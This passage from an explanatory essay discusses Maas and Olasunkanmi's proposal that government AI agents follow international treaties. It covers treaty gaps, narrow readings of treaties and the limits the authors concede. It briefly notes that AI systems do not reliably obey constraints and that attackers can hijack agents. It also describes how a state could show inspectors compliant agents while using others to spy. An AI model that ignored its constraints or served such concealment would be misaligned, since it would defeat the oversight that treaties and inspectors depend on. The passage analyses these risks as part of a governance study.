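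The proposal could also reduce conflicts of law, because agents of two states that have joined the same treaty would follow the same text. But it would not settle many of the hardest cases. No treaty clearly forbids GCHQ from copying the engineer's emails, and states that rely on spying are unlikely to sign one that does. Article 32 of the Budapest Convention would not have permitted the copying in Chelyabinsk, since Russia isn't a member and Gorshkov didn't consent, but it doesn't forbid such copying either. An agent that followed only treaties might therefore copy the data, while one that also followed the *Lotus* judgment probably would not.

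An agent's conduct also depends heavily on how it reads a treaty. The US Supreme Court found nothing in the extradition treaty with Mexico that banned kidnapping a suspect, though such a treaty has little point if either side can take the people it wants. A treaty-following agent that read the treaty as narrowly would do little to reassure Mexico. Maas and Olasunkanmi consider having agents apply the general international rules on interpreting treaties, which take account of a treaty's purpose, or giving each new treaty its own rules and a body to settle disputes.

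They concede that existing international law already governs states' use of AI, that outsiders may consider a particular treaty unjust, and that obeying treaties may be too low a standard. They don't specify what the new treaties should contain, and they set aside agents run by private companies. They also acknowledge that developers still struggle to make AI systems reliably obey constraints, and that attackers can hijack agents. If the idea fails for a few treaties written with AI in mind, they expect it to fail for the rest of international law too.

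Even a reliable treaty-following agent constrains a government only in the work the government gives it. Maas and Olasunkanmi ask whether a treaty should cover every agent a state deploys or only those in certain fields. If the treaty covers only some agents, a government could show inspectors its treaty-following agents and use the others to spy.
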